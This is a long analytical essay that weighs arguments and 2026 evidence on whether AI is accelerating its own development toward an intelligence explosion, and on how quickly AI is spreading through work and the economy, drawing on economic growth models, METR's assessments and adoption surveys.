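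Chalmers gives only brief evidence that gains won't shrink. He wrote that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, leads to a large difference in what they design, such as that between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his case is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence as if it were design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers.

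Both objections succeed against the example of Turing. The first is more damaging. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, but forty-nine generations is still a lot to infer from one person. The second matters less, because Chalmers can replace intelligence with design ability throughout. But he would then need a case in which a better designer built a machine that was itself a better designer, and Turing's case does not qualify because his machines did not design anything.

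Chalmers later reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, producing a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen, perhaps because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Chalmers thought that designing AI might differ from teaching, but he took the comparison seriously. The parody shows that Good's reasoning does not establish an intelligence explosion without evidence about how the gains change from one generation to the next.

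Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't require ever-smarter machines. Computers can run faster and people can copy programs, so he imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even without further gains in intelligence, he thought, this would come close to a singularity. The example is awkward, because most of the project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have built those in a second. But speed and numbers make his conclusion much easier to believe, especially since he allows decades for each step after human-level AI. That is far milder than the explosion within months or hours that Thorstad has in mind.

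### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the more ambitious one. He writes

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power/recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the system does its own designing, optimization power rises with its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives

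dI/dt = cI².

He bases this assumption on Moore's law and advances in software. If systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each doubling has added twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit of added capacity must have halved each time.

Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because chip research increased eighteenfold. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising and that Bostrom's equation would not produce even exponential growth.

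He is right about the effort, but for hardware his inference is mistaken. Research productivity fell eighteenfold in terms of effort per doubling, whereas recalcitrance is effort per unit, which fell enormously because later doublings added so many more transistors. On the figures in Bloom and colleagues, recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.8. If we put that into Bostrom's equation, we get

dI/dt = cI^1.8,

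which is still hyperbolic. Starting from the same growth rate, it reaches infinity only about a quarter later than Bostrom's version.

The objection therefore depends on Thorstad's other claim, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of the transistor count, recalcitrance did go up eighteenfold and the loop eventually slows down, but if intelligence rises with the square root, the loop still explodes. Neither author gives an independent reason to prefer one scale to the other. Bostrom also assumes that a machine twice as intelligent supplies twice the useful effort. This is another form of the proportionality thesis, and it ignores the time spent waiting for experiments and factories. He has not shown that an explosion is likely, but the history of chips does not refute his argument.

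Bostrom's other reasons are mostly scenarios, and Thorstad answers these better. Bostrom suggests that a single insight might turn an ordinary program into a superintelligence, but he gives no evidence that we are one insight away. He also suggests that a machine could improve quickly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad points out that humanity already has those books and that they have improved its abilities only to a limited extent. Developers have since tried something similar by training language models on vast amounts of text. The models became far more capable than most people expected, but the gains took several years and a great deal of human work.

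### Explosions that stop

Thorstad also uses the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. He concludes that the accelerating growth will have had "a relatively modest effect on total population". The effect is modest compared with an infinite population, but there are still about five times as many people as in 1900. Anyone who had planned farms, cities or water supplies assuming that the growth would soon stop would have been badly wrong.

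An intelligence explosion could stop in the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth toward infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, the time AI takes to complete one cycle of self-improvement, to shrink rapidly toward zero. But the paper also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date.

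The earlier table shows that this may make little difference. In the first column, ten doublings took 3.8 years, and the last took less than a month. If training and testing a new system always took at least three months, the doublings would stop speeding up after the fifth, and the formula would never reach infinity. The ten doublings would then take 4.3 years, only about six months longer.

Thorstad argues that if AI improves more slowly than Bostrom expects, a single system is less likely to gain enough of a lead to dominate the world, and people have more time to study the systems and respond. He adds that safety methods designed for today's AI may not suit later systems, so some of the work might be better left to people who will know more. Waiting is reasonable if progress takes many decades. With a minimum doubling time of three months, though, the first five doublings take three years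 and the next five only 15 months, so people who waited to see a thirtyfold improvement before preparing would have used up most of their time.

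## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one. For decades people could only guess how much. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and economists have reduced the dispute to a condition they can test with data.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level that AI technology has reached and R the research effort that goes into improving it, from people and AI systems together. Growth economists usually write

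growth rate of A = cR^λA^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder, as it did in the chip industry.

When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI systems do it, and that research effort grows in step with A, so that AI twice as good supplies twice the effort. Then R is proportional to A, and

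growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

As AI improves, growth speeds up if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slows down if they are below 1.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. For illustration, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. If instead λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7 percent more time. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 5.8 years in the first case and 13.9 years in the second. Growth in the first case is hyperbolic, and its formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years.

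The value of r alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last. The derivation also assumes that effort keeps pace with A. If effort instead grows as A^θ, where θ is below 1, progress accelerates only if θr exceeds 1. For example, if θ is 0.5, r must exceed 2. Much of the current disagreement is about θ, because AI systems still do only part of the research and need computing power to test their ideas.

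### A threshold of 15 percent

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) puts numbers into this condition to assess whether AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

One estimate of r compares two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, has roughly tripled every year. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled every year. Equal growth in effort and results implies an r of about 1.

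The other numbers needed concern θ. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. With r at 1, progress is therefore self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

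The actual gain seems smaller. Anthropic staff who answered a survey in early 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain and the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, but reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

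Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But an average over 16 points can miss a recent rise, and they think the gain per point is increasing. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

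The threshold is less certain than it looks from the single figure, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. The table shows the same calculation for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, again assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
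| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the threshold is below 9 percent, and progress would already be self-sustaining if Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold gain. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

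AI progress can also accelerate without being self-sustaining in this sense, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power are still growing. The world's AI computing capacity more than triples each year. Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these feedback loops add up, and that progress accelerates if their sum exceeds 1. At 9 percent per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the loops that run through revenue would have to add more than about 0.44. Nobody has measured the revenue loops well, and they work more slowly because they depend on building chips and power stations.

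### Higher estimates of r

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more worried. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

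They expect that once AI systems match expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least several million top researchers. These companies now employ thousands.

Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI's contribution to research is still below the level needed for an explosion but is getting closer to it. Both groups also say that outsiders can't estimate the missing numbers until AI companies reveal how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. The two groups' findings aren't independent, though, because Whitfill, who helped produce the estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite, is also one of Cunningham's coauthors, and the whole field relies on a few small datasets.

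The two papers' figures also agree less closely than their conclusions. The 15 percent threshold falls to about 13 percent if r is 1.2 and to about 8 percent if r is 1.9, just below the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. The claim that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends partly on Anthropic's staff having overestimated their gains. They probably did, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them, but nobody has established by how much.

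### Computing power, data and time

A high r would not guarantee an explosion, because researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a larger automated workforce doesn't add computing power. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 trial runs, each a hundredth the size of its final training run. If the final run grows tenfold and the trials have to grow with it, the same computing power covers only ten trials. The company can still run 100 if small trials remain good guides to what works in large models. Trials already use most of the computing power. By one estimate, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs.

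In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Developers already extrapolate from very small models, and better research might let them extrapolate further.

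Better algorithms may need bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and coauthors estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency had grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms wouldn't help until companies had enough computing power to use them, and even a large number of automated researchers would soon run out of useful work. But the pattern could also exist because companies kept building bigger computers and looked for algorithms that suited them. If computing power stopped growing, companies might look for different algorithms.

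Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts. This works well for much of AI research, where tests can show whether a program runs faster, but much less well for biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

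Training a leading model can take three months or more, and having cleverer researchers doesn't by itself remove that wait. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model instead of starting again, or find ways to train with less computing power, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

The gains may also be confined to the parts of AI development that machines can easily improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts what one of them uses to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, which they call a growth spurt. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't be made more than twice as fast on that chip.

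### More researchers or better ones

In most of these models, enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's October model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

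An explosion in AI progress requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does far more of the work it can already do, but people remain the bottleneck on everything else. AI that improves only in capability can do more kinds of work, but the same computers have to handle all of it.

The limit that people impose depends on the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that AI does and those that people do. At an elasticity of zero, the limit is twofold if AI automates half the tasks and tenfold if it automates 90 percent, as in the previous section's bottleneck table. Tadepalli assumes 0.61, so plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. The limits then rise to about 6-fold and 370-fold, provided that researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do. His bottlenecks are much weaker than Thorstad's because of the elasticity he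 assumes, which is hard to measure.

Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). He ran simulations that drew every input at random from its plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them.

That figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli leaves out the need for computing power in training and experiments, which could stop an explosion that his model allows. He also holds the total amount of computing power fixed, although companies are adding to it quickly. His more useful finding is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would remove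 only 24 percent. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical limits came up in 16 interviews as a reason for some doubt about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

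Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Skeptics pointed out that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress, while some of the academics said that raising the subject could make them look like cranks. Both groups therefore have social reasons for their opinions, which are not a substitute for data. The sample is also small and not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

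The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Fifteen people distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was recognizing a good idea, since AI can already produce any number of mediocre ones. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and similarly concluded that self-improvement works best where a reliable tool, such as a proof checker or a software test, can check the result. In nearly all the systems they surveyed, the method of judging stays fixed and people still check the outcome. A system that also revised its own standard of success would be much closer to what Good had in mind, but they found very few of those. However, they could study only published work, and the most advanced systems are inside companies.

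### Longer tasks

METR tracks the length of task that AI models complete half the time. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. For newer models, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, it doubles about every three and a half months, or grows about tenfold a year. The author notes that the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the change is probably not just a result of METR's choice of tasks.

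An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reached at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR could not be more precise because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This shortage of hard tasks is a sign of how fast AI has improved, but it also means that the series can't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

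The tasks mostly involve software, have clear goals and can be scored automatically. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks may be much less reliable at a project whose goal changes halfway through. The measure also tracks only what AI can do. A company could build models that complete ever longer tasks simply by spending more on computing power, so finding out whether AI is causing the progress requires looking at the research itself.

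### Measuring the speed-up in research

Code is the easiest output to count. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July, METR (2026) published a note on what this implies for research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and other work became no faster, then under one standard formula, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Every formula in the note gave a figure above 2.

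Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, says others at METR disagree with him. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. When code takes less effort to write, people may write longer programs or try ideas they would once have rejected, without finding good ideas more often. In May, METR (2026) had warned of a similar problem with surveys. People who use AI to do extra, less valuable tasks can truthfully report working much faster, although the value of their work has risen by less.

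Controlled trials avoid some of these problems, but they have become harder to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, a result that was correct for its time but is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI appears to speed experienced programmers up, though by then METR no longer considered its trial method reliable.

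The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

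Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

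METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 0.8 times the old rate of progress and other causes about 0.2. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the change. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It was much less sure about the 80 percent estimate, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

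Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, though METR was free to disagree with Anthropic in public and did. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

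Anthropic also reports the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But progress is uneven. At OpenAI, GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The share of work that AI completes rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, which is very fast, but that share does not measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 percent refers to working time, and AI makes that part instant while the rest takes as long as before, research goes only about 35 percent faster. AI may also have taken over the easiest work first, and the tasks left to people may be the ones that delay everything else.

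### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

These results are evidence against critics who expected AI to contribute little to its own development. AI progress has accelerated, and AI itself is probably the main cause at Anthropic. Research productivity was falling in most other fields at the same time, so that decline was never a good reason to rule out such an acceleration in AI.

METR's results do not yet show an intelligence explosion. METR compared two periods and found a higher rate in the second, which shows accelerated growth but not, in Thorstad's distinction, accelerating growth. We would see the same result at the start of an explosion or if coding agents had given research a single large boost. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that an AI agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing the next improvement,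 and few studies test for the latter ability.

Even if r stays below 1, a single boost could still make progress much faster for many years. If λ is 0.4, β is 0.5 and r is 0.8, and automation suddenly raises research effort almost sixfold, progress immediately becomes twice as fast. Each doubling then takes 7 percent longer than the last, so the pace returns to its old level only after ten doublings. If each doubling took a year before the boost, these ten would take about seven years, half as long as without it.

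The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up in areas where computers can check the results, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. The ECI and METR's assessment both rely mostly on tasks with clear answers, so they would detect this kind of acceleration but could not show whether it extends further.

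Repeating METR's assessment in a year would help to distinguish these cases. If Anthropic's rate of progress were still about twice the old rate, the boost would look like a one-time increase. A rate three or four times the old one would be stronger evidence for a feedback loop, but not conclusive, because companies are still handing more of their research to AI. This can keep raising the pace until little is left to hand over, even if r is below 1. To estimate r itself, researchers would also need to know how much Anthropic's spending on people, experiments and AI labor had grown over the year, which the company does not publish.

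## How quickly AI spreads through work and the economy

Some critics accept that AI may improve very fast but still expect society to change slowly, because they think the pace of change depends on how quickly people adopt inventions. METR measured the pace of research inside Anthropic, whose staff can use a new model before anyone else. Hospitals, courts and building firms take longer to adopt new tools.

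### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to unfold over decades. They divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives an example of each:

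1. Methods: developers invent large language models.
2. Products: companies build the models into something useful, such as a code editor.
3. Early adoption: individuals use the editor to make simple apps.
4. Adaptation: people and institutions change their habits, structures and rules, until software tailored to each user is normal.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that passes a medical exam has reached only the first stage. To use it, a hospital also needs a product that works with its patient records, doctors who have learned when to trust it, and rules about who is liable for its mistakes.

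In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that many obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI, so better AI can't remove them, even if it improves itself. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also think AI mostly speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. In fields such as law, competition can absorb the gains, since neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both use AI to write twice as many pages.

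Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology," think a normal technology can still be unpredictable. They think AI's social effects are harder to forecast than its technical progress, and they recommend resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to surprises, over planning for particular outcomes. If AI spread slowly, planners would therefore have more time but still wouldn't know much about what to prepare for.

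In a footnote, they admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because if outside obstacles limited AI's effects regardless of its abilities, self-improvement would be no reason to doubt the thesis. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against them on this point, though it isn't evidence that hospitals or courts have sped up.

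Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with their opponents about where progress comes from. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that compares their view with the scenario *AI 2027*, explains that in the scenario superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback between research and everyday use. The need for that feedback would slow AI research only if developers had to learn from customers. In programming and AI research, developers can increasingly learn from their own work.

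### Factory electrification

The electric motor is the standard example of slow diffusion. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

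A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required new factories, and owners often had good reason to wait until the old ones wore out.

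In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long countries took to adopt new technologies, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between countries, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

These histories are good evidence that AI's main gains will be delayed, but a poor guide to how long. If AI takes forty years, as factory electricity did, those gains will arrive in the early 2060s counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in the early 2050s counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. Habits, management and law may change as slowly as they did a century ago, but some of the causes of the earlier delay no longer apply, because companies adopting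 AI already have computers and internet connections, whereas factory owners had to wait for power grids and then rebuild their factories.

### How many people use AI at work

Surveys of AI use in the United States give very different figures, depending on what they count.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August | 53% |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | August | 32% |
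| Businesses that use AI | Reported in December | About 25% |
| Employees who use it daily | August | 16% |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | May | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | May | 2.2% |

The business figure that Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* comes from a Census Bureau survey with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to extra questions that the bureau added last winter. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of roughly 10 percent. A sample that large leaves little random error, but it doesn't prevent bias if businesses that use AI are more or less likely to respond than those that don't.

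At that time, 18 percent of firms used AI, and firms expected the figure to reach about 22 percent by the fall. They therefore seem to have adopted AI slightly faster than they predicted.

Comparisons over longer periods are harder because the survey question changed. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched those plans. In November, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in any business function. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17 to 20 percent over the following months. A chart that combined answers to the two questions would show AI use doubling in about half a year, and nobody knows how much of that increase was real.

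The survey also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. If one company with 100 workers uses AI and nine companies with ten workers each do not, only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 53 percent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting firms by employment raised the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent.

The employee figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Gallup surveys employed members of a randomly recruited panel and weights their answers to match the American adult population. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 23 percent at least a few times a week and 10 percent daily. In the following year, the share using AI at all grew by 18 percent and the share using it daily by 60 percent. Counting users therefore understates the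 growth in AI use, because people who had already tried it are using it more often.

Even so, AI takes up only a small part of the working day, according to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a survey of adults aged 18 to 64 described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). An hour with AI saves about 21 minutes, based on the survey's figures. If workers turned all the saved time into extra output, it would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared, a gain economists would welcome but one far short of a singularity.

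The gains are also very uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults and found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI even once a month. A third of workers say it saves them at least an hour a week, including the 9 percent of all workers who say it saves them at least eight. That 9 percent accounts for more than half of all the time saved. These answers imply that AI saves at least 2.4 percent of a 40-hour week on average, so the two surveys roughly agree, though both rely on workers' own estimates.

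### Using AI and reorganizing around it

In most of these surveys, a user can be anyone from a person who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email to a company that has handed its whole customer service department to AI agents. Most users are closer to the first case. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and two thirds use it only to help workers with existing tasks. Among the firms that have replaced some tasks with AI, 71 percent have replaced only a small number.

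Employees describe the same pattern. In May, 65 percent of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works. Since roughly half of all employees work for such organizations, that 14 percent is about 7 percent of the whole workforce. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how they collaborate. These workplaces resemble the early factories that attached electric motors to their old shafts.

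Suppose an insurer takes twenty days to settle a claim, and a clerk spends one of them writing the assessment. If AI halves the writing time, the customer waits nineteen and a half days. The insurer could settle simple claims on the same day only if it let AI approve payments, changed who is responsible for errors and perhaps got permission from a regulator.

It would also need an AI that rarely makes expensive mistakes. An agent that handles 95 percent of claims correctly saves much less than 95 percent of the work if nobody knows which claims it got wrong, because somebody has to check them all. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a recent paper that recommends measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). If reliability is the main obstacle, though, better AI would speed up diffusion, and fewer of the barriers would lie outside the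 technology than their essay implies.

In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026", published in August, only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Profit is a poor measure of how widely AI has spread, though critics often treat such results as proof that AI does little. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to cut prices too. Flat profits could therefore mean either that no firm has learned to use AI well or that every firm has adopted it.

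### Trials with programmers

Controlled trials don't rely on people's guesses about their own productivity. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided which tasks they could do with AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), though the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

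The trial showed that people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their work, as well as by how much. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the trial was under way. They were different people estimating value rather than speed, so both results could be right, but the trial is a reason to be careful with the survey.

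METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers in 4 percent less. The confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

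METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty hours.

Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 percent, and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of half. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 percent. The actual bias in METR's results is probably smaller, since most participants and tasks weren't affected, but it comes from leaving out the work where AI helps most.

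*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that programmers expected AI to shorten substantially. Programmers can therefore partly predict where AI will help, which makes the tasks missing from the data a more serious problem.

The difficulty of running the trial is evidence that AI use has spread. In early 2025, METR could easily find programmers willing to work without AI. A year later, one programmer said that doing too much work without it felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Unlike the workers in most surveys, these programmers had changed which tasks they took on and how they did them.

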